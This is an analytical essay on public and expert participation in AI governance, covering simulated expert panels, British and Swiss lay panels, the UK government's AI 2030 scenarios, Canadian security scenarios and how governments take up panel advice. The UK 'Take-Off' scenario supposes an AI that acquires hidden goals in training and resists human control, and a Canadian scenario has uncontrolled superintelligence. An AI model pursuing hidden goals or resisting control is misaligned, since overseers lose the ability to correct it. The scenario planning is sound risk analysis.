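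Such panels are already useful for testing questions before human experts see them. The ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, then asked how large the ransom would be if the victim paid. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and answered $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the models' written reasons and reworded the question, and GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median. Organisers could find such faults in an afternoon. They could also rerun a panel when new evidence appears, then ask the human experts only about the answers that changed.

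Language models can also help to list risks. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) gave six simulated participants attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. The participants considered four uses of AI, including a talking toy for children and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and said in each of three rounds what would happen next. Each run produced 27 to 47 distinct risks for the toy and the griefbot. People who worked alone on the same task without AI listed fewer risks, and reviewers judged fewer of these to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society.

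Seven specialists judged about 75% of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic, while a larger group of 170 experts put the share at 93%. The specialists' figure is probably more reliable, since they discussed the risks in long interviews and explained why they rejected some. One rejected data breaches because they can happen with any AI product. The simulated participants' wording also made their risks more likely to be judged systemic, because they wrote about collapsing trust and overloaded courts while human participants wrote about losing a job. A claim that trust will collapse nationwide is systemic by definition, whether or not it is likely, and the experts rated the human participants' risks as more likely and more severe.

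The specialists also added 19 risks that the simulated participants had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether the school or the police would find out. An organiser could therefore use a machine-made list to give experts something to work from early in a workshop, but should ask for their own ideas first, because the list may narrow their thinking, much as an early estimate anchors later ones.

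### Public ratings without a public discussion

The lay people in the simulation answered surveys alone. They heard no witnesses, saw no costs and did not have to choose between policies, so they approved of nearly everything. Across the ten harms in Barnett and colleagues' 2025 surveys, average agreement was 5.65 out of 7, and people gave almost half of the proposals high priority. They strongly supported labels on AI-made social media posts, which the simulation ruled out because nobody can yet identify all such posts. A lay panel that heard this from a witness could have asked whether labelling some posts would still be worthwhile.

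Averages also hide conflict. Responses to the proposal that employers should not replace human jobs with AI varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.23 on a seven-point scale, so many people must have been strongly for or strongly against it. The formula uses only the average agreement of 5.08, which looks like mild approval. In a discussion, the two sides would have heard each other's reasons and might have agreed on a narrower rule.

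Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments could have experts remove impossible policies, run the simulation on harm alone, have experts cost the results, and then let the public vote on them. A lay panel could also read the original and rewritten stories side by side and point out changes they don't believe. Someone who has lost a job would quickly notice that Jenna is still out of work, and the analysts would then know which assumption to test next.

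## Lay panels on AI in Britain and Switzerland

Unlike the people who rated policies for Barnett and colleagues, the members of two lay panels had to defend their opinions to people who disagreed. The People's Panel on AI met in Britain in 2023, and a citizens' assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. Experts spoke to both panels, but nobody held a formal elicitation or tested the members' proposals against scenarios or simulated futures, so the two cases show only what ordinary people recommend when they have time and teaching.

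### Eleven people at the edge of a summit

The British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI (the most advanced models). In the same week, a separate series of events called the AI Fringe covered a wider range of issues. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* (2023) lists among its goals giving a platform to communities that have historically had little voice in such debates. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, recruited 12 people by sortition to follow the week's events, but one fell ill, leaving 11.

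After an introductory webinar, the members attended Fringe events, discussed what they had heard and wrote recommendations. They asked for an international body to govern AI, a British system that gives citizens a central role in decisions, training for people whose work AI will change, and a continuing national conversation.

Much of this concerns who should decide rather than what they should decide, which may be all that 11 newcomers can work out in a week. It is also close to what the organiser, Connected by Data, campaigns for. By 2026 it was the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. The members may well have reached this view by themselves, since people who spend a week listening to specialists discuss the public might want the public to be included. But the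 result would be more convincing if the organiser had no stake in it.

As precautions, Connected by Data set up an advisory group from research institutes, charities, universities and a communications firm, and an independent evaluation began during the preparations, early enough to record what panel members knew and expected beforehand. But the advisory group was not very independent of what the panel heard. It included people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Milltown Partners, Responsible AI UK and Connected by Data itself, four of the five organisations that edited the Fringe's report.

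That report gave the panel its own chapter, alongside chapters from academia, civil society and industry. This brought the members' views to the specialists around the Fringe. The governments were negotiating at the other event, where nobody was obliged to reply to the panel.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

The Swiss assembly was larger and ran longer, and its organisers published much more about how they chose its members. Its final report is the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre is part of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and worked with the University of Geneva and Demoscan, an association that runs panels chosen by lot.

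The Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses of 7,000 randomly selected people, balanced by age and sex. The organisers wrote to them, asking them to complete an online questionnaire about AI and, if they wished, to volunteer for four days of discussion. About one in ten answered, and a quarter of those volunteered.

| | Respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
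| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Home in Vaud, EPFL's own canton | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Politically on the right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, lived closer to the venue and were less often on the right. The organisers corrected for this with a weighted draw, which gives people from underrepresented groups a better chance of selection. Only about 11 volunteers placed themselves on the right. To give the right the same share of the 40 seats as it had among the respondents, each of them would have needed about a 41% chance of selection, compared with 23% for the average volunteer. Only three right-wing members took part, because the draw also had to balance other traits and some people declined.

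A weighted draw can correct imbalances only in the traits that organisers measure and include. The questionnaire asked how people felt about AI, but the report doesn't list this among the traits the organisers balanced. People who will give up two weekends to discuss AI may also differ from their neighbours in ways that no questionnaire covers. Of the people who received a letter, 2.5% volunteered. For another Swiss assembly, the University of Zurich (2025) invited about 22,000 people, and 2,004 (9%) volunteered. EPFL attributes the low response to its questionnaire partly to short deadlines and partly to the technical subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew too little.

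### What the survey of 734 people can support

Before any discussion, 37% of questionnaire respondents felt positive about AI's effect on society, 30% neutral and 31% negative. Most were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking (81%), deepfakes and disinformation (77%), loss of privacy (65%), systems that become too powerful or uncontrollable (63%) and job losses (59%).

Some of the other results depend heavily on the wording. Seventy percent agreed that public authorities should strictly control the development of AI, but the statement mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with survey statements. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% did not know. The report's summary calls this "a clear demand for national governance", which is too strong.

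One result appears as two different numbers. The main text reports that data protection received 36.4% of the answers on what Swiss AI policy should put first, while the summary and EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* report that 68% of people chose it. Both are correct, because each person could give two answers, but they give very different impressions when seen alone.

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that surveys like this give only broad indicators of how the public might judge particular proposals. Nenad Stojanović, the Geneva professor who co-founded Demoscan, says an assembly turns intuitive opinion into reflective judgement because its members have time, information and a neutral setting.

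### Four days and 20 proposals

The members met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day they agreed rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day they heard more experts, listed the issues that mattered to them and voted on their preferences, which left eight clusters of issues. On the third day they cut these to five by merging or dropping some, and five groups each wrote objectives for one. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they had to choose. An editor changed the text on a large screen in front of them.

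| Issue | Proposals to policymakers |
|---|---|
| Role of the state | A federal office for AI; lasting funds for research |
| Access and education | Centres of expertise for training and prevention; more money for sport, culture and social life |
| Work | A tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; support for career changes |
| Traceability | Federal recognition of a label for human-made work; stronger copyright |
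| Responsible practices | Legislation and an independent audit body; a task force on cybercrime |

Further proposals address society at large. One would let authors refuse to let AI use their work, and another would have politicians, experts and citizens jointly check how the national strategy is carried out. The organisers asked for two proposals to society and two to policymakers on each issue, which explains the total of 20 (the English version prints only 19). The equal numbers therefore don't show how much each issue mattered to the members. The report also gives no vote counts, so a reader can't distinguish a unanimous proposal from one that passed by 21 votes to 19.

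Even so, the proposals are much more specific than most survey answers, and one is original. The Swiss members wanted a label that certifies human work and carries a secure digital signature, whereas the labelling rule in the earlier example marks what AI has made. Honest creators would have a reason to use the label, and it would not need the cooperation of people who spread fakes.

A stress test would quickly have found weaknesses. A digital signature can prove who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer worked without AI. Readers might also suspect honest work by people who never apply for the label. Like the earlier rule, this one fails in any future where few readers look for the label, however many creators adopt it. The tax has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which provider caused a job loss when an employer uses several AI products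 and is also cutting costs. At least five of the proposals need public money, and none includes a cost estimate.

No proposal directly addresses the risk of AI that is too powerful or uncontrollable, although 63% of the survey's respondents were very worried about it. The preamble does call for limits on systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. The 272 experts in the Delphi study put dangerous capabilities among the gravest risks, so an expert elicitation before the assembly would probably have brought the subject to the members' attention. They might still have preferred to concentrate on work and cybercrime, but they would have known about this risk when they chose.

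### How speakers, briefings and facilitators shape a result

Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, gave the introduction on the first day and spoke again on the second. The topics of his first talk included open models and Swiss initiatives. The members later asked for lasting funds for EPFL, other Swiss universities and Apertus, a Swiss open language model. His first talk may have contributed to this request but is unlikely to fully explain it, since 57% of survey respondents already had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly.

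The other speakers the report names are Olga Baranova, from the organisation CH++, and the two politicians, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. It names nobody from a right-wing party, a company or a trade union, although the members later proposed a tax on companies and new uses for union funds. The report says that neutrality guided the choice of content but does not explain how the organisers picked the speakers. Newig found that experts had the most influence when their selection was opaque and when the subject was technical.

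Briefing material can influence a panel as much as a speaker can. In the survey alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a single list of rare dangers greatly changed the public's estimates of extinction risk. Facilitators also influence results, mainly through whom they call on and how they summarise a discussion. Demoscan used small groups and an exercise called the "power walk", which shows members that some people find it easier to speak than others. Leaving the final wording to the members was another useful safeguard, because a facilitator's paraphrase can lose the point of a proposal.

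The 39 members who completed the exit survey rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and the facilitators' ability to create a constructive climate at 10.1, so few can have felt pushed. But a high neutrality score is weak evidence that the speakers were balanced, because members cannot notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. A better check would be to show the programme in advance to people who disagree about AI and ask each of them what is missing. Organisers could also follow Involve's advice and let the members choose some of the witnesses.

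In the exit survey, members also had a more favourable view of AI on average than at the start, and the shift was statistically significant. This might be because they learned that some of their fears were unfounded, because an AI research centre had hosted them for four days, or because that month's news had reassured people generally. The organisers could easily have tested the last explanation by putting the same questions to the volunteers (up to 137) who did not get a seat, largely by chance. If those volunteers' views had not changed, the assembly itself would have been the likely cause. To separate learning from persuasion, organisers would need two panels from the same draw that heard different speakers.

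### What a small group chosen by lot can represent

A panel of 11 or 40 people includes most common points of view but often lacks rarer ones. The table shows how likely a simple random draw is to leave out a group completely.

| Group's share of the population | Panel of 12 | Panel of 40 | Panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 1.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 54% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 89% | 67% | 37% |

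Each figure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the group's share and n is the size of the panel. Organisers can reduce the chance of missing a group by balancing the panel for traits such as age, but they can't balance it for everything that matters to AI policy. A panel of 40 will probably include no translator who has lost most of their work to AI and no one who has been denied a benefit by a faulty algorithm. It is better to invite such people as witnesses than to rely on the draw to include them.

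A panel's votes are also poor estimates of public opinion. If 60% of 40 members support a proposal, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%. Even that is too narrow, because members who have talked for four days no longer answer independently. In the People's Panel, one person changing sides would have moved the result by nine percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people measures current public opinion far better.

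A panel can offer evidence of which arguments persuade people with different lives once they have heard one another, and which compromises they can accept. A minister can use this evidence without knowing the exact level of support. The members' explanations and any minority opinions are therefore worth more than the totals, and organisers should record them. The Swiss report gives the members' shared convictions and final wording, but not the case against any proposal that passed.

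### Whether an assembly should decide anything about AI

Some critics doubt that AI needs more public participation at all. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He has five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not respond to a real need for legitimacy.
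- Participation duplicates existing institutions of government.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted, because participants overlook problems and create new ones.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the demand.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. He accepts that AI should be democratised and disputes only how.

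The Swiss case gives some support to the objections about resources and oversights. Four days was more than most people would give, those who volunteered were more educated than those who did not, and the proposals contain little about uncontrollable AI. But the resource objection is much weaker against an assembly than against participation in every decision, because an assembly requires a lot from 40 people and nothing from anyone else. Organisers can also pay members and weight the draw, and the Swiss assembly included a smaller share of graduates than the survey's respondents did. Duplication is a stronger objection in Switzerland, where citizens already vote on many policies. Stojanović replies that a ballot does not give voters the time and information to form a considered view.

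The members largely agreed with Himmelreich about the remedy. They asked for a federal office, an audit body and a task force, all parts of the administration, and wanted citizens to help check how the strategy is carried out. An assembly can therefore be a way to decide what a better administration should do.

Philosophers have also replied to the sceptics directly. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that look plausible but rest on misconceptions, while accepting that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* argues that communities contribute local knowledge that can make AI systems less harmful, and that success depends on setting careful limits according to who participates and what they are deciding.

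The Odyssean Institute criticises only weak forms of public participation. It complains that organisers tell people too little, objects to one-off exercises because it sees democracy as a continuing process, and warns that well-connected English speakers often dominate. The Swiss assembly supports the first complaint. After four days its members proposed an audit body and changes to unemployment insurance, while the American crowd workers, with little preparation, had written that AI "should be controlled and have limits". But more teaching about AI would not have fixed the label or the tax, because the members needed to know how particular options might fail.

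The institute also quotes Himmelreich with approval, including his point about resources. But his objection applies more strongly to the institute's own plans, because a process with experts, modellers and an assembly costs far more than an online survey.

### Which questions to give an assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose giving a citizens' assembly a very broad remit, which is to help set the pace at which the most advanced AI develops. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if confident that the others will too.

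Suppose a company gains 4 points if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever its rival does. Slowing down is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to slow down too. Landemore and Tang argue that this much confidence requires inspection and a witness that every side believes. Inspectors who are hired by the companies and use the companies' own safety thresholds would not reassure a rival government.

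An assembly might be more credible, but its members could not inspect a model themselves and would depend on specialists. The argument also relies on the payoffs. If racing against a rival that has slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, each side would do best to race even if a witness made it certain that the other would not.

Seven weeks earlier, Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, had proposed a narrower remit that separates four tasks.

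| Task | Role for an assembly |
|---|---|
| State what society values and how much risk it will accept | Well suited, because members can take their time |
| Find the technical cause of an incident | Unsuited; it needs speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy |
| Respond to an emergency | Set limits in advance, within which officials can act quickly |
| Judge whether institutions acted legitimately | Well suited, after the event |

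This division is sensible, and it answers part of Himmelreich's worry about oversights, since specialists would keep the technical work. Most of the Swiss proposals are harder to place, because a federal office, a tax and a label are neither statements of values nor technical diagnoses. Xiyue probably would not exclude them, because the article praises the French climate convention for turning an emissions target into concrete policies. But designing a policy involves both kinds of question, and separating them takes work. For the label, specialists can judge whether a signature is hard to forge, while panel members decide if protecting human artists is worth some suspicion of everyone who does not apply.

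The technical tasks also involve value judgments. An engineer can find out why a system failed, but whether the failure was serious enough to report depends partly on which harms people care about. An assembly could set the threshold for reporting in advance.

An assembly would gain most from the missing modelling stage when setting emergency limits. Suppose members decide that a regulator may shut down a widely used AI model for up to three days without asking parliament. They would be weighing the danger of a faulty model against the harm to hospitals and businesses that rely on it. If analysts could show them that three days is too short to repair most faults, or that hospitals would have to cancel operations after one day, members could change the limit before anyone had to use it.

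## The British government's AI scenarios and the route from panel to policy

An assembly that wanted to test an emergency limit could start from scenarios a government has already written. The Government Office for Science publishes scenarios for AI in 2030 so that British departments can check their policies against them. The project includes the expert stage and a simple form of the testing stage, which uses discussion instead of a computer model. The lay stage is nearly missing. A small public exercise accompanied the first set of scenarios, but none appears in the published account of the second set.

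### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios quickly, to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) and a related paper on risks. The project began by identifying five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who controls and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

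The team described two plausible extremes for each of the five factors, which gives 32 combinations. It compared every pair of outcomes and removed the combinations that made no sense together. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The other eight were also coherent, so a policy that works in all five published scenarios could still fail in one the experts did not choose.

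For the 2026 scenarios, the office kept the five uncertainties and added a sixth, job displacement, because AI can be widely used without many people losing their jobs. Thirteen government bodies joined the workshops. Sixteen outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle, reviewed drafts or gave advice. None of the experts came from a trade union or consumer group, although jobs are one of the main subjects.

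### What the 2026 scenarios describe

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scale covers only what is plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI well ahead of the systems of early 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
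| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028, AI shares fall sharply, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download become nearly as good as the best private ones. This spreads the economic benefits widely but also helps criminals, whose attacks generally outpace defences.

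The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, with AI able to do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, British unemployment reaches recession levels, and the profits go abroad. This pair is the most useful part of the set for a minister because it shows how much could depend on ownership and on how firms use AI, even at the same level of capability.

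In Take-Off, the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training, resists human control, and already runs critical systems. Take-Off is the only scenario in the new set with a capability score of 5, and has the lowest possible security score. The first set included a scenario with a capability score of 5 and a safety score of 4. Officials who use only the new set therefore cannot test a policy against extremely capable AI that people control reliably.

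The office revised the set because AI had changed so much since 2023. Chatbots had given way to agents that carry out long tasks, the Chinese company DeepSeek had weakened America's lead, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth. The office also added Augmented Growth for balance, because it had deliberately left favourable futures out of the first set. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, since AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively. In the scenario about mass job losses, the office raised adoption from 3 to 5, because AI would have to be widely used to replace that many workers.

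The new scenarios are already becoming outdated. They cite an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that leading models in February 2026 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. In November, METR reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

### A retraining levy in five futures

The office advises officials to ask, for each scenario, what would help or hinder their policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or adapt now. Suppose officials are considering a levy on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses, and would spend the money on retraining. The Swiss assembly proposed a similar tax. The verdicts in this table are an illustration based on the scenarios, not the office's own.

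| Scenario | Can Britain collect the levy? | Does retraining lead to jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Yes, but there is little to collect | Usually, often at lower pay |
| Open Frontier | Often not, since many firms adapt free models themselves | Usually, often at lower pay |
| Augmented Growth | Yes | Yes, many new roles appear |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies owe most of it, and Britain has little leverage | Only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
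| Take-Off | Only if Washington, which controls access to the best systems, allows it | Only half find new jobs, mostly outside office work |

The levy works best in the two futures with the fewest job losses, and in Open Frontier there may be no provider to tax. People discussing whether the levy is fair could easily miss this problem. Officials could make the levy more robust by charging employers who replace staff with AI, whichever model they use. They could also direct some of the training towards care, construction and other work that requires physical presence, which is less affected than office work across the scenarios. The last question in the guidance is how officials would know which future was approaching. For the levy, they could track entry-level hiring and the share of firms that run their own models.

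The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own work. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios with a capability of 3 or more, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry. Leaving out the two slow scenarios saved time, but the department did not test how a health plan would fare if AI improved less than expected. The published account does not mention interviews with patients.

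The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to test policies. It does not name a decision that changed as a result, and no other known source does either. Officials may have changed plans without saying so publicly, since departments rarely publish the options they drop.

### The 32 people who discussed the first set

In the public exercise for the first set of scenarios, the research company Thinks brought together 32 people in three places, with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. At the first workshop, they discussed all five scenarios and how much weight to give safety, capability, use and constraints. At the second, online workshop, they ranked the risks and opportunities and considered who should act on them.

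The participants agreed that safety came first and should never be sacrificed to make AI more capable. Their favourite scenario was "AI Disappoints", in which jobs and society stay much as they are. The scenarios were designed to emphasise risks, which probably influenced these answers, but participants had expressed more concern than excitement even before reading the scenarios.

This is the closest the British government is known to have come to joining all three stages on AI, but the participants judged future scenarios instead of policy options. The office also acknowledged that they were not the "informed citizens" that a full deliberation produces, and that experts thought a much larger exercise was necessary. Its advice to policymakers on priorities, risks and opportunities repeatedly concerned how to communicate with the public, and made only modest use of the finding that people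 would accept less capable AI in exchange for more safety.

### Canada's exercise on national security

Canada held a similar but much shorter exercise on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day. The participants were security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, and there was no lay panel.

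*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures built from uncertainties about how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers lead the field. In "AI Stall", progress stops. In "Precarious Precipice", advanced AI is mostly controllable but leaves society vulnerable. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Several rivals control such systems in "Hypercompetition", a single actor does in "Hyperpower", and nobody does in "Rogue ASI". The Canadian scenarios therefore include extremely capable but controllable AI, which the British ones lack, and show that such AI could still lead to war or tyranny.

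The Canadian report pairs each future with a response, such as promoting adoption if AI stalls, but does not test each response in the other futures. The report also warns that excessive adoption could gradually push people out of decision-making, so a government that promoted adoption because it expected a stall could make that problem worse if progress continued.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that nobody develop superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable, and that governments consult citizens on how much risk to accept. They do not describe how a government would do this. No Canadian decision is known to have followed from the workshop.

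### Attempts to give panels a route to power

The Citizens' Track on AI is trying to build such a route at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting first held in July 2026. The United Nations says it brings governments together with companies, civil society, academics and technical specialists, but does not list members of the public chosen by lot.

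More than 50 people attended the campaign's first meeting in March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The campaign made a written submission to the Dialogue in May and launched publicly in Geneva on 7 July. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the campaign's main proposal, which is that organisers of international AI meetings should create "docking points" where they would hear and consider the results of public deliberations from around the world. The campaign also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that would connect them to global meetings, and practitioners to share good evidence and teaching materials. At the end of July the Citizens' Track on AI published further recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it began designing a toolkit for community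 assemblies. Its supporters include the Odyssean Institute.

Most panels on AI have had nobody obliged to listen to them, and a docking point would fix that. But the Dialogue exists to exchange good practice and encourage common approaches, so national governments would still have to turn any recommendation into rules. The campaign's claim that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock" is optimistic. The UN has made no known commitment to create docking points.

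A proposal for Britain came from a meeting in Edinburgh on 26 March 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes it as a stakeholder assembly, which is different from a citizens' assembly. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, and sat at 13 tables. After each of three sets of talks, every table wrote three policy actions on cards. Facilitators grouped the cards on a wall and marked duplicates to show where agreement was strongest.

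Several tables independently asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI with long-term funding. This is better evidence of support than a show of hands after a speech, though the participants had given up a day to deliberate and so probably already favoured deliberation. The published recommendation goes further and names the university as the assembly's institutional partner. The university wrote the recommendations, which it states are not a verbatim record, and employed all three speakers in the session that produced the request. The university may well be a suitable host, but the government should choose one through an open competition. No official reply to the proposal is known.

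Parliament offers a more established route. A select committee takes evidence from anyone, and the government is expected to respond to its report within two months. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee had received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It lists academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI among its witnesses, but no lay panel. A panel's organisers could send its recommendations to a similar inquiry, and if the committee adopted them, the government would be expected to respond. The recommendations might still achieve little. The deadline for a response to the 2026 report passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee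 on Human Rights*.

### Four levels of uptake

"The government listened" can mean very different things, so it helps to separate four levels of uptake.

| Level | Evidence that it happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | An official document refers to the panel | The first British scenarios report describes the views of the 32 participants |
| Answered | An authority accepts or rejects the recommendations, ideally with reasons | President Macron replied to the French climate convention in June 2020 |
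| Used in a decision | Records show that the recommendations influenced a choice | An Irish parliamentary committee worked from the assembly's report on abortion |
| Made law | A binding rule contains the recommendation, whole or in part | Ireland's abortion law of 2018 |

A policy that resembles a panel's recommendation does not show that the panel influenced it. The People's Panel on AI asked for a global governing body in 2023, and less than two years later the UN created the Global Dialogue. There is no evidence that the panel influenced the UN's decision, and many governments and campaigners had been asking for something similar.

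No lay panel on AI described so far is known to have got beyond the first level with a national government. The Odyssean Institute's British assembly has not reached the first level, and no results from it have appeared.

### What Ireland and France achieved

The Irish assembly is the usual example of success. A judge chaired it, and its 99 other members were chosen to reflect the population. It spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution then banned in almost all cases. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted wanted to change the constitutional clause, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee studied the report and recommended a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change, and a law allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks took effect in January 2019.

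Even in this case, the law did not adopt everything the members recommended. Eighty percent of them had voted to allow abortion for serious foetal abnormalities that are not fatal, but the law does not include this as a separate ground.

The 150 members of the French climate convention, also chosen by lot, had a harder task. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They made 149 proposals. Most passed easily, but a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour won only about 60% of the vote, and the members rejected a 28-hour working week.

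Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter". He then rejected three of them, including the speed limit and a tax on dividends, and accepted the other 146. Ministries and parliament weakened many of these. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which ended flights on only three routes. In early 2021, the members gave the government's use of their proposals an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

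Some of the difference comes from the questions the assemblies were asked. Ireland's assembly faced one main decision that a referendum could settle, while the French proposals affected dozens of industries, each with its own ministry and lobbyists. AI policy is closer to the French case. An assembly on AI would probably have more effect if it answered one or two questions that a named authority had agreed to decide by a set date.

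### Why uptake does not show that the advice was good

Governments choose which advice to take. Suppose a panel makes ten proposals and the ministry adopts four, three of which it had already planned. The uptake rate is 40%, but the panel changed only one decision. The ministry may also have picked the four because they were cheap or popular, and left out the one that would have helped most. Counting adopted proposals also gives a ban on three air routes the same weight as a measure that transforms an industry.

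A referendum defeat is also weak evidence of what voters think of an assembly's proposals. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that had grown out of a later citizens' assembly, with 67.7% voting against the one on the family and 73.9% against the one on care. The government had changed the wording on care, so that result does not show what voters thought of the assembly's own version.

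Whether advice was good depends on what it was meant to achieve. Abortion was largely a question of values, and the referendum was a fairly direct check on whether the assembly's judgement resembled the public's. The French convention had an emissions target, and neither its members' votes nor the government's approval could show how many tonnes a proposal would save.

Most AI proposals combine both kinds of question. Before the government replies, a panel could therefore publish what it expects each proposal to achieve and by when, so that others can check the results later. Testing the proposals against scenarios can reveal some faults sooner. For example, even if a government enacted the retraining levy exactly as a panel wrote it, the government would have few providers to charge in the Open Frontier scenario.
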